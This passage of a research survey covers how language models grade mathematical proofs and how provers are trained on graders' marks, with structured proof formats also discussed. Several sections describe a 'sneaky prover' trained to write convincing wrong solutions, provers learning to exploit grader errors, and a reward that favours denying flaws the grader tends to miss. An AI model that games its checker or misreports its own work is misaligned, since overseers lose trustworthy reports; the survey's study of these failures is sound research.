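Some of the lost "correct" proofs contained errors. Huang and colleagues reviewed samples of the rejections that contradicted the experts' marks. Of the 20 sampled from GPT-5, nine identified a critical error that the experts had missed, nine identified a minor one, and two were baseless. For the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 were baseless. The reviewers started from the model's objection, which may have made them more willing to accept it. Still, the large difference between the models suggests that rejecting a proof after any objection suits only graders whose objections are usually sound.

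### Averaging marks from different models

Mahdavi and colleagues averaged marks from Nvidia's Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On 90 proofs that humans had also marked, a single Nemotron mark had a correlation of 0.56 with the human marks, and the mean of five had a correlation of 0.73. The two Gemini models reached 0.74 and 0.77 with one mark each. The equally weighted average of all three graders reached 0.80, and fitting the weights to the 90 proofs did not improve it.

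Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 0.34 points more on average than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same proofs with the same marking schemes, largely because it gave partial credit to work that 3.1 Pro marked as 0. The human marks were closer to 3.1 Pro's. This difference is nearly twice the improvement from the researchers' training method, which raised a small model's average mark from 0.97 to 1.15. Switching versions of Gemini after training could have hidden that improvement or made it look three times as large, so the researchers used the same graders throughout.

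Averaging also failed to correct Nemotron's high marks for attempts that contained no mathematics, only the problem prompt repeated for tens of thousands of characters. Nemotron gave these attempts 7 points on all five draws and described one as a "complete, rigorous synthetic geometry proof". Even when both Gemini models gave 0, the average was 2.3, more than most real attempts earned. The researchers therefore used only Gemini 3.1 Pro's mark when Nemotron's was the highest and the three marks spanned at least four points. This rule affected 53 of 7,199 attempts. It lowered the correlation on the 90 proofs to 0.77, but none of those proofs was empty, so that set could not measure the rule's benefit.

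### MABGrader

Ospanov and colleagues found that grading a proof repeatedly helps little. When the grader had a reference solution and a marking scheme, taking the most frequent of 16 marks gave a QWK only about 5% higher than using a single mark. Their alternative, MABGrader, tests arguments for different marks over 16 rounds.

It treats the choice of mark as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who has to decide which of several slot machines to play next. The gambler wants to play the machines that have paid well, but also to learn more about those that have had few plays. Here the eight possible marks are the machines. The model writes a justification for each mark, then acts as a judge and rates from 1 to 5 how fair the mark is. The method rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1. After it has tried each mark once, it chooses the mark g with the largest value of

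$$\hat\mu_g+c\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_g}},$$

where $\hat\mu_g$ is the mark's average rating so far, $N_g$ is the number of times the method has tried it, and t is the round. The second term favours marks with few ratings, and c, which Ospanov and colleagues set to 0.25, controls how strongly.

Suppose that after eight rounds a mark of 5 has the best rating, 0.75, and a mark of 3 is next, with 0.5. The method tries 5 again. If the new rating is only 0.25, the average for 5 falls to 0.5, and its total in round 10 is 0.5 + 0.38 = 0.88. The total for 3 is higher, 0.5 + 0.54 = 1.04, because 3 has been rated only once, so the method tries 3 next.

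On the 48 damaged USAMO solutions, Gemini 3 Pro Preview's QWK was 0.63 with MABGrader, compared with 0.46 for the best majority vote of 16. Qwen3.5-27B's rose from 0.41 to 0.57 and Kimi K2.5's from 0.28 to 0.35, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's stayed at 0.66. Much of the improvement came from less lenient grading. Gemini's bias fell from at least +1.3 points to +0.34, perhaps because the model also had to argue for low marks. Qwen overcorrected, and its bias went from about +1.8 to −0.98. No model reached the 0.70 QWK that the researchers regard as acceptable. MABGrader also needs a reference solution and a marking scheme.

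### Choosing the best of n proofs

A grader can also improve the proofs a system produces. In *best-of-n selection*, a model writes n proofs of one problem, and a grader picks the one to submit. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each of a set of hard olympiad problems, then choose among them by four methods:

- It judged each proof correct or incorrect, and the program took any that passed.
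- It marked each proof from 0 to 7, and the program took one with the highest mark.
- It compared the proofs in pairs in a knockout tournament.
- It compared every proof with every other, and the program calculated a rating for each from the results.

The last method uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which a proof with rating $r_i$ beats one with rating $r_j$ with probability $1/(1+e^{r_j-r_i})$. The program finds the ratings that best fit the outcomes and submits the highest-rated proof.

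A single proof was correct 26% of the time. The pass/fail and marking methods raised this to about 36%, and ranking by comparison raised it to 47%. On 60 problems for which humans had graded all eight proofs, the pass/fail and marking methods stopped improving after about five proofs, but ranking continued to improve. Comparing every pair was only about 3% better than the knockout, although it takes 28 comparisons for eight proofs instead of 7. Comparison probably helps because separate verdicts produce ties. If a lenient grader passes four proofs, its verdicts don't distinguish the correct one, but a direct comparison may reveal that one proof justifies a step that another only asserts.

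The same model wrote and judged the proofs here, which was probably a disadvantage. In a separate test, o4-mini agreed with human verdicts on 81.3% of its own proofs but 86.9% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

### Why more attempts also select mistakes

A larger n gives the solver more chances to write a correct proof, but it also gives the grader more chances to accept an incorrect one. If the solver can't solve a problem and the grader passes each incorrect proof independently with probability 20%, the chance that at least one incorrect proof passes is 20% for one proof, 83% for eight and 99.9% for 32. Even a grader that passes only 1% of incorrect proofs will pass at least one of 100 incorrect proofs 63% of the time.

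The highest mark among several proofs tends to overstate that proof's quality. Suppose eight proofs are equally good, and the errors in their marks are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The highest mark will be too high by 1.4 points on average, or by 2.1 if there are 32 proofs. When the proofs differ in quality, selection finds better ones, but the winner's mark is still inflated. If quality and error vary equally, half of the winner's lead over the average mark is error, on average. A fresh grading by a different grader gives a fairer estimate than the mark that won the selection.

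Rare, extreme errors are worse, because they can make selection pick a bad proof over a better one. Nemotron's marks for empty write-ups had this effect. These attempts were mostly on problems that the model otherwise failed, so an average mark of 2.3 could make an empty attempt the best in its group. Before the researchers added their rule, such attempts inflated the model's best-of-n scores. More attempts per group would have made each group more likely to contain an empty one.

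### Grading, revising and grading again

Instead of discarding a flawed proof, a system can send the grader's objections back to the solver. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built such a loop from prompts to an existing model, without further training:

1. The model writes a solution, with instructions to present only partial results if it can't find a complete proof.
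2. It reviews and improves its work. This gives it a second allowance of reasoning, since Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its limit of 32,768 tokens on the first attempt.
3. The same model, now with a verifier's prompt, checks each step and writes a list of problems.
4. Optionally, it reviews the list and deletes objections that are mistaken.
5. It revises the solution and returns to step 3. If it disagrees with an objection, it can reword the passage to prevent the misunderstanding.
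6. The system accepts or rejects the solution.

The verifier separates *critical errors*, which break the argument, from *justification gaps*. After a critical error, it skips the steps that depend on the error but still checks independent parts, such as other cases. After a gap, it assumes the unproved claim is true and continues. With both rules, a single list of problems can cover most of what needs fixing.

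The system accepts a solution only if it passes the verifier five times out of five, and gives up if critical errors or major gaps persist. This strict rule makes more sense in a loop than in an exam, because a false objection usually leads only to another revision. But the rule protects less than it seems to against errors that the verifier seldom detects. A proof with a flaw that the verifier detects in 30% of readings has a 17% chance of passing all five, and if ten independent drafts each have such a flaw, at least one will probably pass. Revision can make this worse by removing only the errors that the verifier detects. Huang and Yang observed that the verifier seldom missed critical errors, but they did not measure how often it missed them.

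The pipeline reportedly solved five of the six IMO 2025 problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. The reported score of about 85.7% is 36 points out of 42, not five sixths. For comparison, MathArena had each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose one for human marking. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. GPT-5 came out after the contest and its training data may have included the problems, but this would have helped it in both tests.

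MathArena also tested the pipeline itself, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a 2025 contest for university students. The pipeline scored 94.5%, against 57.7% for Gemini alone. Some of that gain may come from extra computation, since the pipeline makes many calls for each problem and Gemini alone made one attempt at a time.

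## Writing proofs in a structure that is easier to check

All of these methods are attempts to improve the grading of a proof as written. Authors can also make a proof easier to check by writing it differently. When a proof is in ordinary prose, the grader has to work out whether a sentence states a new fact or justifies the previous one, which earlier facts it relies on, and how long a temporary assumption stays in force. If the author states this explicitly, the grader can concentrate on whether each step follows.

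### Lamport's numbered steps

Lamport proposed the best-known format of this kind in *How to Write a Proof* (1993). In a later note on the paper, he recalls that the format grew out of proofs about algorithms, where he kept losing track of what he had already proved.

A proof in this format is a numbered list of statements, each followed by its own proof, which either cites earlier steps and assumptions by number or, if it is longer, is another numbered list one level down. The last statement in every list is "Q.E.D.", which stands for whatever that list has to prove, so the author must explain how the earlier steps establish it.

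Lamport (2011), in *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, applies the format to a four-sentence proof from Michael Spivak's textbook *Calculus*. The theorem is that a function f with a positive derivative throughout an interval is increasing there. In outline, the prose proof takes two points p < q in the interval. By the Mean Value Theorem, the derivative at some x between them equals (f(q) − f(p))/(q − p). The derivative is positive, so f(q) > f(p). Here is a slightly shortened structured version:

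```
Theorem. Let f have a derivative f′ that is positive at each
         point of an interval I. Then f increases throughout I.

1. For the theorem, it is enough to suppose that
     (a) p and q are points of I
     (b) p < q
   and deduce that f(q) > f(p).
   Proof: Definition of "increasing".

2. Some x between p and q has f′(x) = (f(q) − f(p))/(q − p).
   2.1. f is differentiable on [p, q].
        Proof: 1(a) and the theorem's hypothesis.
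   2.2. f is continuous on [p, q].
        Proof: 2.1; differentiable functions are continuous.
   2.3. Q.E.D.
        Proof: 1(b), 2.1, 2.2 and the Mean Value Theorem.

3. f′(x) > 0 for every x between p and q.
   Proof: 1(a) and the theorem's hypothesis.

4. Q.E.D.
   Proof: By 2 and 3, (f(q) − f(p))/(q − p) > 0.
   By 1(b), q − p > 0, so f(q) > f(p). By 1, this is enough.
```

Writing the proof in steps reveals two omissions. Spivak never explains why comparing two points proves the theorem, and he uses the Mean Value Theorem without checking that f is continuous. Step 1 adds the explanation, and step 2.2 adds the check.

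The second omission is harmless here but would matter if the theorem changed slightly. Suppose the derivative had to be positive only inside the interval, not at its endpoints. The prose proof would read just as well, but the theorem would be false. For example, let f(x) = x for 0 ≤ x < 1 and f(1) = 0. The derivative is 1 everywhere between 0 and 1, but f drops at the end. In the structured version, step 2.1 would fail because the hypothesis no longer covers the endpoints. Lamport notes that when a proof cites every assumption it uses, a text search shows where each hypothesis is used. A grader could have used such a search on the proofs about dual graphs in *QEDBENCH*, none of which used the condition that the graph was connected.

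The format also limits what a step may cite. The proof of step 3 can't use step 2.1, because the author may have proved 2.1 under assumptions that hold only inside step 2. A grader therefore knows exactly which earlier statements each step may cite.

The author still has to decide where to stop adding detail. Step 2.1 relies on the fact that an interval containing p and q contains everything between them, which a first-year student might want to see written out. Lamport's rule is to add detail until the lowest steps are obvious, then add one more level.

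### Leron's levels

Uri Leron, a mathematics educator, proposed a different kind of structured proof in 1983. His example proves that infinitely many primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. *Comprehending Structured Proofs* (Fuller, Weber and colleagues, 2014) reproduces it almost word for word.

Level 1 gives the plan. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes, $p_1=3, p_2, \dots, p_n$. The proof constructs a number $M$ that has a prime factor of this kind but is not divisible by any prime on the list. A passage between the levels, which Leron calls an "elevator", explains how to find $M$. The obvious candidate, $4p_1p_2\cdots p_n+1$, leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4 and may have no suitable factor. Adding 3 instead of 1 corrects the remainder, but then 3 divides the result. Leaving 3 out of the product fixes this and gives $M=4p_2\cdots p_n+3$. Level 2 shows that $M$ has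 the required properties, and level 3 proves the lemma that a product of numbers leaving remainder 1 also leaves remainder 1.

Leron wanted students to see the plan and the reasons for it before the details, whereas Lamport mainly wanted to prevent errors. In the example, the structured proof assumes that if no prime factor of M leaves remainder 3, they must all leave remainder 1. This overlooks 2, which an ordinary version of the same proof rules out by noting that M is odd. Any reader can repair the gap, but Leron's format doesn't prompt the author to notice it. In Lamport's format, the author would have to justify the claim about the factors, which requires the fact that M is odd.

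### Comprehension and error detection

Fuller and colleagues tested whether Leron's format helps students understand a proof. After a pilot with twelve students, they began by interviewing six others. Three of the six liked the opening summary, but five complained that the proof jumped around, so they had to remember a claim while they looked for its justification.

In an online experiment, 300 mathematics students at leading US universities each read either Leron's example or a calculus proof that a certain equation has no nonzero solution. The researchers randomly assigned them an ordinary or a structured version. The students then answered questions without looking back at the proof. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

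| Question | Calculus, ordinary | Calculus, structured | Primes, ordinary | Primes, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better summary | 63 | 76 | 67 | 74 |
| Apply the idea to another problem | 61 | 53 | 45 | 38 |
| Identify the reason for a step | 85 | 84 | 54 | 40 |
| Relate the proof to an example or diagram | 69 | 78 | 91 | 63 |

Only two differences were statistically significant. The structured version helped students summarize the calculus proof but made it harder for them to apply the primes proof to an example. The first difference was only just significant (p = 0.043), and with nine comparisons it could easily be due to chance. The students were also new to the format. The experiment gives little reason to expect that changing the layout alone would improve comprehension. Teaching people how to read proofs may help more. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof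 Comprehension*, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis gave students a booklet on explaining the logical links in a proof to themselves, and these students scored nearly one standard deviation higher on a comprehension test than untrained students.

None of these comprehension tests measured whether a format helps readers find mistakes. *Students' Feedback on Teaching Mathematics Through The Calculational Method* (Ferreira and Mendes, 2009) came closer, with a study of *calculational* proofs, in which the author writes a reason between each expression and the next. Lamport recommends much the same style for chains of equalities.

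Ferreira and Mendes gave 100 first-year students two false proofs that √4 is irrational, one calculational and one in prose. Only 26 students noticed anything wrong. Of these, 18 found the mistake only in the calculational proof, 2 only in the prose proof and 3 in both. The other 3 simply objected that the statement was false.

The difference is large, but the format may not be the only cause. The two proofs contained different mistakes. The mistake in the calculational proof was the claim that 2 divides 4 only once, which is easy to check, while the mistake in the prose proof was treating a certain number as even. The students' course also taught the calculational method. In addition, anyone who found one mistake had little reason to look for another. A better test would put the same error in both formats and show each reader only one format.

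A tidy layout can also mislead readers. Weber describes a 1989 study by Martin and Harel in which trainee primary teachers accepted flawed arguments set out in two columns but rejected valid proofs written as paragraphs. Experts may be less easily misled. Inglis and Alcock tracked readers' eye movements in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* (2012) and found that undergraduates spent proportionately more time on surface features than mathematicians did.

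### Why few mathematicians write this way

Lamport's main evidence is his own experience. Years after finding an error in a textbook proof of the Schröder–Bernstein theorem, he reread the proof several times and could see nothing wrong with it. When he rewrote it as a structured proof, he found the error again within minutes. He and Martín Abadi also rewrote the proofs in one of their papers and discovered serious mistakes in almost every one, although the theorems were true. In their next project, structured proofs repeatedly exposed false conjectures.

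These cases are persuasive evidence for rewriting a proof in detail, but weaker evidence for the structured format. Lamport first found the textbook error while expanding the half-page proof into five pages for a class, before he had invented structured proofs. A mathematician who later looked for the same error missed it when he wrote a structured proof, and found it only when he typed the proof up for Lamport to read. Perhaps anyone who has to explain every step to another person will find more errors, whatever the format.

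The usual objections are that structured proofs are long and hide the main idea. Even Spivak's four sentences took about 40% more space in Lamport's first structured version, mostly because of the added reasons. A referee of one of Lamport's papers found the proofs tedious and complained that they did not separate routine manipulations from surprising steps. This is a disadvantage for referees, who usually look for the hard part first. Lamport's remedy is to put a short sketch before the proof at any level that needs one. Another referee, whom the editor had asked to check the proofs, found the structure very helpful and thought it might be the only way to make a long proof both detailed and readable.

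The format therefore seems better suited to checking a proof than to learning its ideas. But the author does the extra work, while much of the benefit goes to the referee and later readers. An author who believes the theorem and expects the journal to accept an ordinary proof has little incentive to spend longer writing a structured one. In a note on *How to Write a 21st Century Proof*, Lamport writes that mathematicians received his second talk on the format more calmly than his first, about twenty years earlier, but were still not ready to try it.

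### Training models to write for a weaker checker

Effort is a smaller obstacle for a language model, which can rewrite a proof in minutes. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained models to write solutions that a weaker model could check. They did not prescribe a layout. They repeatedly trained three kinds of model:

- A small *verifier* learned to predict whether a solution was correct.
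- A *helpful prover* learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted.
- A *sneaky prover* learned to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted.

The sneaky prover's solutions gave the verifier examples of convincing mistakes. As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. People checking solutions under time pressure judged the helpful prover's work more accurately than before but the sneaky prover's work less accurately, so the training had made correct solutions clearer and incorrect ones more deceptive.

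The experiments used grade-school word problems, where a program can check the final answer. They don't show that the method would work for proofs, in which a bad argument can reach a correct conclusion.

Training one model to be both accurate and easy to check can reduce its accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) avoids this by leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions. The paper reports clearer solutions without a loss of accuracy, but its data come from grade-school problems, and it leaves measuring the improvement with human readers to future work.

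### Proofs as networks of small claims

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* adapts Lamport's idea for model graders. A model rewrites an ordinary proof as a set of *modules*, each with its premises, its conclusion and a proof in natural language. A *dependency graph* records which other modules' conclusions each module uses. The graph may not contain a loop, so two lemmas can't each depend on the other. A second structure records which assumptions each module inherits, much as Lamport's levels do.

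The method grades a proof in four stages:

1. The model translates the proof into modules. It can then compare the translation with the original and correct any differences.
2. The model checks each module separately. It sees the module and the exact statements of the results that the module uses, and assumes those results are true.
3. Another call reads all the objections and decides which ones matter, according to how strict the user wants the grading to be.
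4. The program repeats the process several times and rejects the proof if any run rejects it.

Each check is short however long the whole proof is, which should help because language models often perform worse on long inputs.

The researchers compared Pseudo-Formalization with asking the same model to find errors in the original text. On the olympiad-level solutions in Hard2Verify, both methods found about 90% of the incorrect steps after eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini, but Pseudo-Formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per solution. On 100 research papers whose authors had later acknowledged errors, Pseudo-Formalization found more of these errors than the direct method, but each method still missed roughly 40% after eight runs.

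The hardest test used 16 AI-written proofs of research-level results, in which expert referees had identified 24 errors. In a single run with GPT-5.5, Pseudo-Formalization found 66% of the errors and direct grading found 54%, a difference of about three errors. Almost the same share of each method's objections matched a referee's, 77% for Pseudo-Formalization and 76% for direct grading. Pseudo-Formalization needs many more calls per run, but extra computation alone does not explain its advantage, because repeating direct grading barely increased the number of errors it found. The sample is small and includes only proofs on which the referees agreed, so it probably leaves out the most debatable cases.

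The improvement came only partly from dividing the proof into parts. Stating the premises of each claim also seems to help. On Hard2Verify, grading the translated proof in one call worked better than grading the original in one call. Checking each original step separately did worse than the full method, even when the model could see the rest of the solution.

### Errors that lie between the steps

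A grader that checks steps one at a time can miss a mistake in how they fit together. In one example from the paper, an early result shows that a set S of numbers cannot contain both d and −d. A later lemma treats this as meaning that all the nonzero members of S have the same sign, which is false for a set such as {1, −2}. The model found the mistake because it was given the exact wording of the early result alongside the lemma. If it had been given only the lemma, with the stronger claim listed as a premise, the reasoning could have looked correct.

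Kempe's flawed proof of the four-colour theorem shows why the premises need as much care as the steps. A colour swap is safe only if it covers a complete patch, but Kempe's first swap can enlarge the second patch, so the patch as originally identified is no longer complete. A grader who checked for completeness at each swap would find the error. Every module might pass, though, if the translation left out the word "complete" or described both patches only as they were before the first swap.

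A dependency graph also can't reveal a missing case unless some module has to show that the cases cover everything. In Lamport's format, the Q.E.D. step does this. Even if loops are banned, a proof can still be circular if it relies on an outside result that is equivalent to its conclusion.

Translating a proof into this structure can also hide its errors. A model that rewrites a flawed proof may supply a missing condition or strengthen an earlier lemma, and the grader would then pass a proof that the author didn't write. Comparing the translation with the original can catch this, but a model that does both may misread the same passage twice. If the modules were written in Lean, a program would check that they fit together, but not that they match the original text.

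The researchers suggest training models to write their proofs as modules from the start. This would remove the translation step, but the model that made the mistake would also choose the premises, and a model trained to satisfy the checker could learn to present a doubtful claim as an assumption. The final theorem must therefore be compared separately with the original problem, a check the researchers added for the research-level proofs. A separate reading of the whole proof could also help the grader notice a missing case or a condition that the modules never use.

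## Training models on the marks of a proof grader

Kirchner and colleagues trained models to satisfy a checker on word problems, where a program could confirm the answers. Other researchers now train models to write proofs in a similar way, with a model grader's marks as the measure of success. The method is *reinforcement learning*, and the mark serves as the *reward*. A common version has four steps:

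1. The model in training, called the *prover*, writes several proofs of one problem, often 16.
2. A model grader marks each proof.
3. A program subtracts the average mark from each proof's mark.
4. The program adjusts the prover so that it becomes more likely to write proofs like those above the average, and less likely to write proofs like those below it.

Nobody has to read the proofs, so the prover can practise on thousands of problems.

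### What a false acceptance does in training

A false acceptance makes a score too high in a benchmark, but in training it also changes what the model writes next. Suppose the prover writes 16 flawed proofs of a problem it can't solve, and the grader passes one of them. The average mark is 1/16, so the passed proof is 0.94 above average and the others are 0.06 below. The prover then learns from this problem only to write more proofs like the one the grader wrongly passed.

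Uniform leniency does less harm than errors that favour some flawed proofs over others. If the grader gives every proof of a problem one point too many, subtracting the average mark for that problem removes the extra point.

A simplified example shows how quickly training can raise a grader's false acceptance rate. Suppose that on problems the prover can't solve, 90% of its proofs have obvious flaws, which the grader passes 2% of the time, and 10% have subtle flaws, which it passes 50% of the time. The grader's overall false acceptance rate is 6.8%. If in each round the prover writes each kind of proof in proportion to how many the grader passed in the round before, the rate rises to 37% after one round and 49% after two, although the grader has not changed. An error rate measured before training can therefore be far lower than the grader's error rate on the proofs the prover writes after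 training.

Correct proofs can come to outnumber subtly flawed ones if the prover sometimes writes a correct proof. Suppose that 10% of the proofs are correct and the grader passes 95% of those, while 80% have obvious flaws and 10% have subtle ones. The share with subtle flaws rises to 31% after one round of training, then falls to 22% after the second and 13% after the third. To save computation, the recipe in *QED-Nano* removes problems that the model never solves. The example suggests that this also protects against exploitation of the grader, although a model's grades determine which problems count as solved.

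### How DeepSeek trained a grader

In November 2025 DeepSeek released a model that writes and grades proofs in ordinary language. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, explain how they trained it. Their grader sees the problem and the proof, without a reference solution or a marking scheme for the problem. It writes an analysis and gives one of three scores:

- 1 for a complete proof with every step justified
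- 0.5 for a proof that is sound overall but has minor errors or leaves out details
- 0 for a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap

The researchers collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a random sample. If an expert gives a proof the score s and the grader gives it s′, the grader's reward in training is

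$$R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}},\qquad R_{\text{score}}=1-|s'-s|.$$

The first factor is 1 if the reply has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

This reward has a weakness. Suppose an expert gives a proof 0 because its main lemma is false. A grader that overlooks the lemma, invents a mistake elsewhere and also gives 0 earns the full reward of 1. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second grader, which they call a *meta-verifier*. It reads the first grader's analysis and judges whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. Experts had scored a set of analyses for it to learn from. The first grader's reward then became

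$$R_V=R_{\text{format}}\cdot R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}},$$

where the last factor is the second grader's score for the analysis. An invented flaw can now bring the reward down to 0, even when the score for the proof is right.

With this change, the average quality rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the quality ratings came from the second grader, and the first grader had just been trained to get high ratings from it. The rise probably reflects fewer invented flaws, but expert marks would have been better evidence.

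### Rewarding the prover for honesty

Shao and colleagues noticed that when a prover wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to rate the proof as correct, even when the separate grader easily found flaws. Dekoninck and colleagues had seen a similar tendency in the models they tested. Of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions they analysed, only 114 stated that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of those.

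DeepSeek's prover therefore has to follow each proof with an assessment of it, and part of its reward depends on that assessment. If the grader gives the proof s and the prover gives it s′, the reward is

$$R=R_{\text{format}}\cdot\bigl(0.76\,s+0.24\,R_{\text{score}}\cdot R_{\text{meta}}\bigr),$$

where the second grader now judges the prover's assessment.

Take a proof with a fatal flaw that the grader finds, so that s = 0. If the prover admits the flaw and gives itself 0, then $R_{\text{score}}$ is 1. With a sound assessment, the reward is 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 × 1 = 0.24. If the prover denies the flaw and gives itself 1, $R_{\text{score}}$ is 0, and so is the whole reward. The table adds other cases, assuming that the layout is right and that the second grader approves of the assessment:

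| Proof | Grader's score | Reward if the prover gives itself the true score | Reward if it gives itself 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Minor error, which the grader finds | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw, which the grader finds | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Fatal flaw, which the grader misses | 1 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

In the last row the formula rewards the denial, because it compares the prover's assessment with the grader's score rather than with whether the proof is actually correct. If the grader catches a given kind of fatal flaw with probability c, the prover's assessment receives an average reward of 0.24c for admitting the flaw and 0.24(1 − c) for denying it. Admitting the flaw is better rewarded only when c is above one half, so the honesty term should encourage a prover to admit errors the grader usually catches but deny those it usually misses.

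The honesty term is also useful on problems too hard for the prover. If all 16 proofs fail, a reward based only on the proofs is the same for each, so the prover learns nothing. With the honesty term, attempts that admit failure score higher than the rest.

### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the grader needs new examples to learn from. Shao and colleagues first helped experts label these proofs by showing them several of the grader's analyses, then automated the work:

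1. The grader analyses the proof many times.
2. The second grader checks each analysis that reports a flaw, also several times. The report counts as confirmed if most of these checks agree with it.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score.
4. If no analysis reports a genuine flaw, the proof gets 1.
5. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to experts.

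This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training. It works because confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and because running many analyses, as in pessimistic verification, catches flaws that a single analysis often misses.

But if the grader finds a flaw only 1% of the time, all 32 analyses will miss it 72% of the time. The proof is then labeled "correct", and the next grader learns to accept it. The procedure improves the grader on flaws it sometimes notices, but can make it worse on flaws it almost never notices. Shao and colleagues write that quality checks showed good agreement with experts, but give no figure.

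### The contest results

For the hardest problems, the finished model searched for a proof over up to 16 rounds of grading and revision, stopping when a proof passed 64 gradings out of 64. These are the reported scores:

| Contest | Score | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 83.3% (35 out of 42) | Five of six solved |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 73.8% | Four of six solved, partial credit on one |
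| Putnam 2024 | 118 out of 120 | Eleven of twelve solved, minor errors in the other |

The best human score in that Putnam was 90. "Mathematical experts", whom Shao and colleagues do not name, marked the proofs. Their marks are unofficial, but they are more informative than the results on 91 of DeepSeek's own problems, which the company's grader marked. All three contests took place before the model's release, so its training data may have included some of the problems.

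The contest scores are good evidence that a prover can learn to write valid proofs from a model's marks. A prover that had only learned to exploit its grader's mistakes would not have satisfied human markers on so many problems, unless the markers were very careless.

### How well a trained grader transfers

The Open Proof Corpus made it possible to train a much smaller grader on human verdicts. Dekoninck and colleagues started from an 8-billion-parameter model, R1-Qwen3-8B, and rewarded it for matching the judges' verdicts on 1,733 proofs. The table shows how often it agreed with human verdicts on two sets of other proofs:

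| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 292 proofs from the corpus, one verdict | 70.7% | 83.8% |
| 292 proofs from the corpus, majority of five | 71.3% | 88.1% |
| 560 Putnam proofs, one verdict | 72.1% | 75.0% |
| 560 Putnam proofs, majority of five | 72.4% | 77.0% |

The 88.1% equals Gemini 2.5 Pro's result on the same proofs, which is impressive for a model that anyone with a good graphics card can run. But reaching that score takes five verdicts per proof, and the test proofs came from the same kinds of contest as the training proofs. On undergraduate problems, which made up only 5% of the training data, most of the gain from training disappeared. The untrained model did about as well on the Putnam proofs as on the others, so greater difficulty is not the obvious explanation. The grader had probably learned a lot about the particular contests, provers and judging rules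 in its training set.

A second experiment with the same starting model supports the same conclusion. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained the model on 20,904 proofs from sources other than the Open Proof Corpus. Three models supplied the verdicts for most of these proofs, and the researchers kept a proof only if all five verdicts agreed. People then checked samples from 30 sources, and the researchers dropped 12 of those sources because agreement was too low. The trained model's accuracy on proofs from the Open Proof Corpus rose from 70.8% to 75.7%. This was less than half the gain from training on the corpus itself, with twelve times as much data, although label quality may explain some of the difference.

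A prover's proofs change as it learns, so a grader trained on its early proofs will be grading different ones a few hundred training steps later.

A grader can also become too strict during training. Kong and colleagues trained one on about 2,000 expert annotations, most of them for proofs chosen because they were hard to judge. They found that training directly on these annotations could push the grader towards rejecting almost all proofs, including correct ones. To counter this, they had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, and added the repaired proofs to the training data if two strong models accepted them.

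Yang and colleagues had the opposite problem. Early in training, their graders tended to accept proofs, and an acceptance took fewer words than a rejection that explained the flaw. A standard training formula gives every reply the same total weight, so each word of a 500-word acceptance counts ten times as much as each word of a 5,000-word rejection. The formula therefore strongly reinforced careless acceptances that happened to be right. Giving every word equal weight instead produced long, repetitive replies, so the researchers settled on a mixture of the two formulas.

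They also had another model check the replies for odd behaviour, such as loops or abrupt verdicts, and withheld the reward when it found any. In the runs that collapsed, such replies appeared first, and severe deterioration often followed within 5 to 10 training steps unless they were filtered out. With both measures, accuracy on 238 human-labelled proofs rose by 5 percentage points for the smallest model and by 10 points, to 82.4%, for the largest. Those gains are for the whole training method, so they don't show how much each countermeasure contributed.

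### Provers trained in 2026

The model in *QED-Nano* has only 4 billion parameters. It first learned to imitate proofs by DeepSeekMath-V2, then trained on marks from 0 to 7. A small OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, gave the marks, using marking schemes written by Gemini 3 Pro. The table shows the prover's scores at each stage, as a percentage:

| Stage | IMO-ProofBench | ProofBench | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
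| Original model | 20.4 | 19.5 | 55.8 |
| After imitation | 39.5 | 33.3 | 57.5 |
| After training on marks | 40.0 | 44.9 | 67.5 |

Training on marks added almost 12 points on ProofBench but nothing measurable on IMO-ProofBench. One possible reason is that both the training schemes and the grader's instructions were modelled on ProofBench's, so the prover may have learned what that kind of scheme rewards. The gain on IMO-AnswerBench, in the third column, is harder to explain this way, because that benchmark compares final answers with known ones and the prover can't raise its score by sounding convincing. Some of the gain could still come from the model finishing more of its replies, since it often rambled until it ran out of space after imitation, and training on marks made its replies shorter.

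The researchers chose their grader by how well it ranked different solutions to the same problem, because a constant difference in severity does not affect training. A strict instruction to follow the marking scheme reduced the average error against human marks from 1.43 points to 1.21. A grader six times larger was barely more accurate, at least against Gemini 3 Pro's marks. Adding a reference solution made the chosen grader slightly worse.

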